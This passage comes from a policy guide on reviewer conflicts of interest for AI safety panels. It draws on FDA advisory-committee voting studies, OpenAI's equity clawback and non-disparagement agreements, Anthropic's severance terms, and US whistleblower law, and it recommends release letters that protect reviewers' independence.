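| Sponsor and competitors | 1.16 times (p = 0.48) | 54% |
| Seat on an advisory board for the sponsor only | 4.97 times (p = 0.005) | 83% |

Pham-Kanter concluded that exclusive ties were associated with a bias towards the sponsor and that ties to several companies were not. This makes sense if someone who consults for five drug companies doesn't depend much on any of them, or if gains at one offset losses at another. But the two estimates are fairly close, and their difference could be partly due to chance. The estimate for ties to several companies, 1.16 with a p-value of 0.48, is also compatible with a moderate bias.

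The study can't show that money caused the votes. A company may choose advisers who already think well of its drugs, which could explain much of the advisory-board result. A study of former lab employees would have a similar problem, since people who believe in a lab's approach to safety are probably more likely to join it and keep its stock.

### The 2007 cap on waivers

The FDA Amendments Act of 2007 required the FDA to reduce the rate at which it granted waivers by 5% of the 2007 level each year, to at most 75% of that level by 2012. The FDA could grant a waiver only if the committee needed it to get essential expertise, and had to publish the type and size of the interest before the meeting. In 2008 the agency adopted its own stricter policy, under which people with more than $50,000 in conflicting interests generally couldn't take part at all.

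FDA officials and drug companies complained that the rules made it hard to fill committees. They had some support from Eastern Research Group, a consultancy the FDA had hired, which reported in 2007 that members with waivers tended to have stronger research records and doubted that the agency could easily replace them. Public Citizen and other critics replied that the FDA was granting far fewer waivers than the cap allowed, so the cap couldn't be causing the vacancies. Congress removed the cap in 2012.

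The critics were probably right about the cap itself, because an agency that hasn't reached its limit can still grant another waiver. But the rules as a whole may still have kept some experts away. Some may have declined to apply because of the paperwork or the $50,000 limit, and they wouldn't appear in any count of waivers. Slow government appointments can also leave seats empty. The cap can't explain much of the later fall in how often the FDA asked committees to vote, since that fall lasted until 2021.

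An AI panel could record why each candidate drops out. If it only lists the waivers it granted and refused, it won't know whether candidates are dropping out because of its equity rule.

Filling the empty seats with people who own no stock doesn't guarantee independence either. In *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, Kanter and Mankowitz (2026) point out that the FDA has paid less attention to conflicts among members who represent patients and consumers, some of whom work with groups that drug companies fund. An AI panel could have the same problem with members from nonprofits that rely on donations from lab employees.

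### Applying this evidence to a large equity stake

Most of the conflicts in the FDA data were far smaller than the example reviewer's $1.62 million stake. In the meetings that Lurie and colleagues studied, 19% of the consulting arrangements were worth more than $10,000, and 30% of the investments were worth more than $25,000. The FDA also recused some people with the largest conflicts, so the data include few votes that could show how such conflicts affect voting.

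A larger stake probably creates a larger bias, but nobody knows how much larger, and the bias may not grow in proportion to the stake. The advisory-board result suggests that a close relationship with a company can matter more than the amount of money, and a former employee often has both. Equity also differs from a consulting fee, because a consultant may hope to be hired again, whereas a shareholder gains from a good result regardless of her relationship with the company.

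The finding about ties to several companies applies only partly here. A reviewer with $800,000 in each of two rival labs might have little reason to favour one over the other, but someone with $1.6 million in one lab and $10,000 in the other has, for practical purposes, an exclusive tie. If the panel is writing a safety standard that would cost both labs money, even a reviewer with equal stakes has a financial reason to oppose it.

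Lurie's reassuring recount is also a poor guide to a small, closely divided panel. Suppose seven people vote on whether a lab can release a model, and each independently has a 50% chance of approving it. The chance that a majority approves is then 50%. If three of them have stakes that raise their own probability to 60%, as in Pham-Kanter's result for exclusive ties, the chance of a majority rises to 59%. If the stakes raise it to 83%, her figure for advisory-board members, the chance of a majority rises to 80%. Waivers are therefore much riskier when a panel expects a close vote than when it is checking a model nobody is worried about.

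## Clawback and non-disparagement clauses tied to equity

A clawback clause lets a company cancel or take back equity that someone has already earned. It often comes with a non-disparagement clause, a promise not to criticise the company, even truthfully. If a reviewer's contract lets the lab take away her shares when she criticises it, a waiver that excuses her for owning shares whose price might fall doesn't address that threat.

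Owning shares gives a reviewer a reason to reach favourable findings, and a clawback clause adds a reason to keep quiet even if she thinks the lab is reckless. If a harsh finding has a one-in-fifty chance of making the example reviewer's old lab cancel her $1.62 million stake, her expected loss is $32,400, compared with $3,400 from the same chance of a 10% fall in the share price.

The two conflicts probably affect reviews differently. The share price responds to the panel's findings, whoever writes them, but cancellation depends on what the reviewer herself says. She can therefore protect her equity from cancellation by letting a colleague write the critical chapter, or by calling a test "limited" when she thinks it is useless. This is more likely to make a review bland than false, and blandness is hard for a board to detect.

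### OpenAI's exit documents

OpenAI's agreements are the best-documented example. *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024) reported on 17 May 2024 that departing staff had to promise never to criticise the company or risk losing equity they had already earned. Vox published the contracts five days later. At the time, this equity took the form of profit participation units, which staff held through a company called Aestas.

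In its exit letter, OpenAI (2024) told departing employees to sign a release of legal claims within 60 days if they wanted to keep their vested units. But the release became void unless they signed it within seven days, and OpenAI held people to the shorter deadline. When one departing employee asked for two more weeks, a representative warned that not signing "could impact your equity".

A leaver who signed got nothing new in return, only the units she had already earned. She gave up nearly all her legal claims against OpenAI and accepted these terms, none of which had an end date:

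- She would not make disparaging or derogatory statements about OpenAI to anyone in a way "reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation".
- She would keep the terms of the release secret from everyone except her immediate family, lawyer, accountant and tax adviser.
- If OpenAI proved that she had broken these promises, it could take back the equity and claim damages and legal costs.

Even true criticism could breach the agreement, because the clause covered derogatory statements as well as defamatory ones. The release let the signer give information to government agencies and take part in their investigations. A reviewer on a federal panel might have relied on that exception if the panel's work counted as an investigation, but a reviewer working for a private audit firm or a nonprofit's review board could not.

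OpenAI had more powers under OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), which Sam Altman signed as chief executive:

- If a leaver didn't sign a release within 60 days, her units fell to zero, and she had to return any payouts she had received on them since leaving.
- OpenAI could remove a holder for cause, or because it decided in good faith that keeping her would be "materially adverse" to its interests, and then cancel all her units. It is less clear whether it could do this to someone who had already left in the ordinary way.
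- It could buy out a former employee at any time, at fair market value.
- It could choose who took part in tender offers.

A forced buyout at fair market value can still cost a reviewer money, because private shares can have several prices. If the example reviewer's old lab bought her 10,000 shares at the 409A valuation of $60, she would get $400,000 less than at the funding-round price and miss any later rise. Some former OpenAI staff feared that the company could take their units for nothing, because they had told the tax authority that each new grant was worth $0, according to CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company's control over their millions of dollars* (2024). That seems unlikely, because a right to future profits can be worth nothing when it is granted and a great deal later. OpenAI said that it had never required a repurchase at $0.

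Exclusion from tender offers was a subtler threat. One departing employee refused to sign the first release and hired a lawyer, so OpenAI sent him new documents. It no longer threatened to cancel his units, but warned that if he didn't sign, he could not join future tender offers or any other sale it arranged. He would still own the units, but he might have to wait years for a public listing before he could sell any. As Vox pointed out, OpenAI could do this and still truthfully say that it had never taken back anyone's vested equity.

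Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to claw back vested equity was "egregious and unusual", but TechCrunch had reported two months earlier that SpaceX could buy back former employees' vested shares, in some cases for nothing, and exclude people who broke company policies from tender offers. SpaceX now owns xAI, so a board considering a former xAI researcher should ask which terms apply to her stock.

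### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal and OpenAI's reply

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, left OpenAI in 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly. He refused to sign the non-disparagement agreement, and estimated that the equity he was giving up was at least 85% of his family's net worth, slightly more than the example reviewer's 81%. He mainly wanted to remain free to criticise the company, although he wasn't yet sure what he would say. He was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined.

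OpenAI replied that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Altman apologised and said he hadn't known about the provision. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that it had been there since 2019 and that the company had noticed it about a month before. Both men had signed documents that contained such terms. This is a good reason not to accept an executive's informal assurance about what a company's contracts allow, though it doesn't prove that Altman's account was false, because executives do sign long contracts without reading every clause.

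On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units", whether or not they had signed (CNBC, 2024). Kokotajlo should therefore have kept his units. The company also removed non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit documents and released most former staff from theirs (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses*, 2024). In June it promised to revise its documents and not to force anyone to sell at fair market value, CNBC reported.

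OpenAI may well never have cancelled anyone's equity, but the threat could still pressure departing employees to sign, because they didn't know whether the company would carry it out. Kokotajlo, who refused to sign, thought he had given up a large sum.

The release excluded only agreements in which OpenAI had also promised not to disparage the employee. Piper said in a comment on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post about who might still be silenced, that this exception applied to OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever and probably to the leaders who had left to start Anthropic. Companies tend to make mutual promises with senior people, whom a review board might most want as reviewers.

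### Whether the clauses affected reviewers

The post estimated that more than 500 people might have signed OpenAI's agreement. Its list included people in senior roles at the US and UK AI safety institutes and at Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. Several people on the original list then said they had never signed. But someone who had signed couldn't say so, so readers couldn't tell whether the people who stayed silent had signed.

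Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher who had been under one of these agreements, thought the post exaggerated the problem. He doubted that evaluators and officials felt very constrained in their official work, since they already had good reasons not to attack AI companies in public. He also thought OpenAI would have looked terrible for enforcing the clause. But he agreed that the agreements were highly inappropriate and did more damage when they bound prominent people.

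Hilton is probably right that few evaluators wrote their reports in fear of a lawsuit. But a board can't check this from outside, because there is no record of what a reviewer decided not to write.

Beth Barnes of METR sold all her OpenAI equity in 2023, but her promise not to disparage the company didn't end with the sale. OpenAI released her from it by email the next year, though she found the email's legal status unclear because the original agreement could be changed only in writing signed by both sides. She didn't recall fear of financial penalties ever affecting her decisions, but she thought having signed probably had some effect, because she wanted labs to trust her to keep her word. She later received legal advice that the whole agreement was unlikely to be enforceable.

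Another former employee wanted to announce that OpenAI had released him, but noticed that he still couldn't mention that the agreement had existed and had to ask for permission. The wording of the release emails varied, so two people could truthfully say that OpenAI had released them and still have different obligations.

Barnes thought confidentiality agreements limited criticism of labs more than non-disparagement clauses did, because confidentiality covers anything a person saw inside the company. She also mentioned labs' informal power, since a lab can make life harder for a critic's colleagues or be less willing to work with the critic. Releasing someone from a non-disparagement clause leaves both the confidentiality agreement and the lab's informal power in place.

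### Anthropic's severance agreements and later changes

In July 2024 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that the company had never tied non-disparagement agreements to vested equity, but had routinely included non-disparagement terms in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said this conflicted with Anthropic's mission. He also said the company had been removing the terms since 1 June and would not enforce old ones against people who raised safety concerns about the company.

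This gave Anthropic less leverage than OpenAI had. An Anthropic employee who refused to sign a severance agreement might lose the severance pay, but not shares she had already earned. Some of the agreements had also been secret, but McCandlish said that anyone who had signed one was now free to say so. Anthropic would still honour its remaining obligations, including mutual agreements, so a former employee of either lab may still have made a promise that affects her reviews.

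OpenAI's 2023 Aestas agreement may no longer describe what a former employee can lose, because ordinary stock has since replaced the units it covered. Anthropic's public listing removes the threat of exclusion from tender offers, but it doesn't cancel promises made in old severance agreements.

Some former OpenAI staff now criticise the company openly. In April 2025, twelve of them filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against it, and one, Todor Markov, called Altman "a person of low integrity" (Fortune, 2025). This is only weak evidence that former staff feel free to speak, because the law usually protects statements to a court more than blog posts or audit reports.

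OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers whom it accused of sharing confidential material (Riley, *OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers accused of sharing confidential material*, 2026). The researchers said the firings would make safety staff afraid to raise concerns, while OpenAI called their conduct a breach of trust (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). Nolan, in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (2026), argues that labs alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. A company has legitimate reasons to protect its secrets, and these firings don't show that it would punish an authorised reviewer. But a former employee who saw them may reasonably want written permission before using anything she learned at work.

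### Legal limits on silencing clauses

Suppose the example reviewer concludes that her old lab's tests for dangerous capabilities are too easy to support its safety claims. Panels exist to make findings like this. But the lab has broken no law and nobody has been hurt, so her finding isn't a report of wrongdoing, which is what most US law on silencing clauses protects.

SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids impeding anyone from reporting a possible securities law violation to the SEC, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule also applies to private companies. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 because its separation agreements required departing employees to give up whistleblower awards. In 2024 whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI's agreements (Associated Press, *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's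 non-disclosure agreements with employees*). The SEC responded to the complaint, but it was unclear whether it had opened an investigation (The Washington Post, *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say*).

The rule would protect the example reviewer if she told the SEC that her old lab had misled investors about its test results, but not if she wrote in a panel's published report that the tests were too easy.

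**US labour law** gives reviewers only limited protection from these clauses. In *McLaren Macomb* (2023), the National Labor Relations Board ruled that an employer acts illegally merely by offering a severance agreement with a broad ban on disparagement or on revealing its terms. The ruling rests on employees' right to act together over pay and working conditions, so it could protect a complaint that the lab overworks its safety team, but probably not a judgement about the lab's model. It generally excludes supervisors, so it may not help someone who ran a testing team. In 2025 the board's acting general counsel withdrew guidance based on the ruling, and a later board can overturn the ruling itself, so a lawyer should check that it still stands.

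**California's rules on separation agreements** protect speech on more subjects. Under a law in force since 2022, an employer can't use such an agreement to stop a departing employee from discussing unlawful acts in the workplace, including harassment, discrimination and anything else she reasonably believes is illegal. But a badly designed safety test usually isn't an unlawful act, so the example reviewer's finding would fall outside this law too. The employer must also give the employee at least five business days to consult a lawyer, a requirement that OpenAI's seven-day deadline would often have just met.

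SB 53, California's frontier AI law, requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so some safety failures are also legal violations. If a lab skipped a test it had promised to run, a reviewer who criticized the omission would be reporting a violation. The Act also forbids contracts that stop certain staff from reporting violations or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is roughly the risk of an incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

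That protection covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The Act doesn't clearly protect someone who left 14 months ago, and a private review board isn't on the list of recipients.

**The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act** is still a bill. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it on 15 May 2025, and by June 2026 it had not left the Senate's health and labour committee, according to wtfvote.us' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it by early January 2027. Grassley wants it partly because AI companies have allegedly used restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements, and 22 groups have backed it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection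 Act*.

The bill would ban retaliation against people who report AI security vulnerabilities or violations. Its definition of a violation includes failing to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, so a whistleblower wouldn't always need to identify a broken law. This would help a reviewer who told a regulator about a serious danger. Most technical criticism concerns less serious problems, and the bill wouldn't protect a reviewer who published a report finding only that a lab's evidence was weak.

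### What to get before the appointment

Since these laws leave ordinary technical criticism mostly unprotected, the board needs a contract that protects it. It should begin by reading every agreement the reviewer has signed with the lab, including the documents for any exchange of units into stock and any email that released her from earlier promises. The intake described earlier will produce most of these. The board should also ask her to sign a short statement:

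> No obligation to any AI company limits what I can say in this review, and no company can cancel, buy back or block the sale of my equity because of what I say in it.

A reviewer with a secret agreement can't honestly sign this statement. She can decline without revealing the agreement, and the board then knows to send her to a lawyer. If a reviewer can sign it and her documents support it, the board may need nothing from the lab except permission to use confidential information.

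Otherwise the board should get a release letter from the lab. It could read:

> The company releases the reviewer from every non-disparagement and non-interference term in the attached agreements, and from any duty to keep those terms secret, in her work on this review, its report and later discussion of either. It will not cancel or reduce her vested equity because of that work, and will not buy it back unless it buys back equity from all former employees on the same terms. She may join every tender offer on the same terms as other former employees. This release continues after she sells her shares, binds the company's successors and overrides earlier agreements.

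Both the reviewer and someone with authority to bind the company should sign the letter, to avoid the doubt Barnes had about her email. It should cover later discussion because a reviewer may have to explain her findings to a legislature or defend them when the lab disputes them.

The promise of equal access to tender offers matters because a company rarely has to explain why it left someone out. If the company promised only not to punish the reviewer for her review, she would have to prove its motive. With a promise of equal access, she would only have to show that other former employees could sell and she could not, which is much easier. In May 2024, a former OpenAI employee asked the company whether it would ever exclude anyone from tender offers, and under what circumstances. He had received no answer when CNBC reported on this in June. A board can ask the same questions and attach the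 replies to the letter.

The release should also state that no restriction on the reviewer's speech continues after she sells her shares. Otherwise a board might reasonably assume that a reviewer who has sold everything no longer has a conflict, when she may still owe damages if she criticises the lab.

The letter shouldn't remove all confidentiality, and no lab would sign one that did. A separate agreement can state which information she may use, who may see it and how long the lab has to ask for redactions. It should limit those redactions to trade secrets, security details and personal data, so that the lab can't remove a finding because it is embarrassing. The letter also shouldn't give her extra equity or a special right to sell.

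Better still, the board can ask each lab for a standing release that covers any former employee who joins one of the board's reviews. The board then doesn't have to name anyone in the request or negotiate again for each appointment.

### If the company refuses

The board should first find out what the lab objects to. If the lab only wants tighter protection for trade secrets, a narrower letter may be enough. If it won't promise to leave her equity alone, or won't let her criticise it in the review, she shouldn't help judge its models.

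A federal waiver doesn't release a reviewer from a private non-disparagement agreement. If she sells or surrenders her equity, the lab has nothing left to cancel, but her promise not to disparage it remains. Her lawyer might advise that the promise is unenforceable, as Barnes's did. But under the 2024 OpenAI release, disputes went to private arbitration and the loser generally paid both sides' legal costs, so even a reviewer with a strong case might prefer not to test it.

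A government body may be able to compel her to give evidence. OpenAI's release allowed her to comply with a valid order from a court or an authorised agency, as long as she promptly told the company about it. Such an order could make her disclose specific facts, but it is a poor substitute for a reviewer who can choose what to investigate.

She can still review unrelated companies, and the board can find someone else to review her old lab. If nobody else has the knowledge, the board can refuse to start the review until the lab signs a release. An outside auditor has some leverage because the labs that signed the White House accord need an auditor they can call independent. The board's report should also record that it asked for a release, what the lab refused, and whether the lab had signed one for any other former employee.
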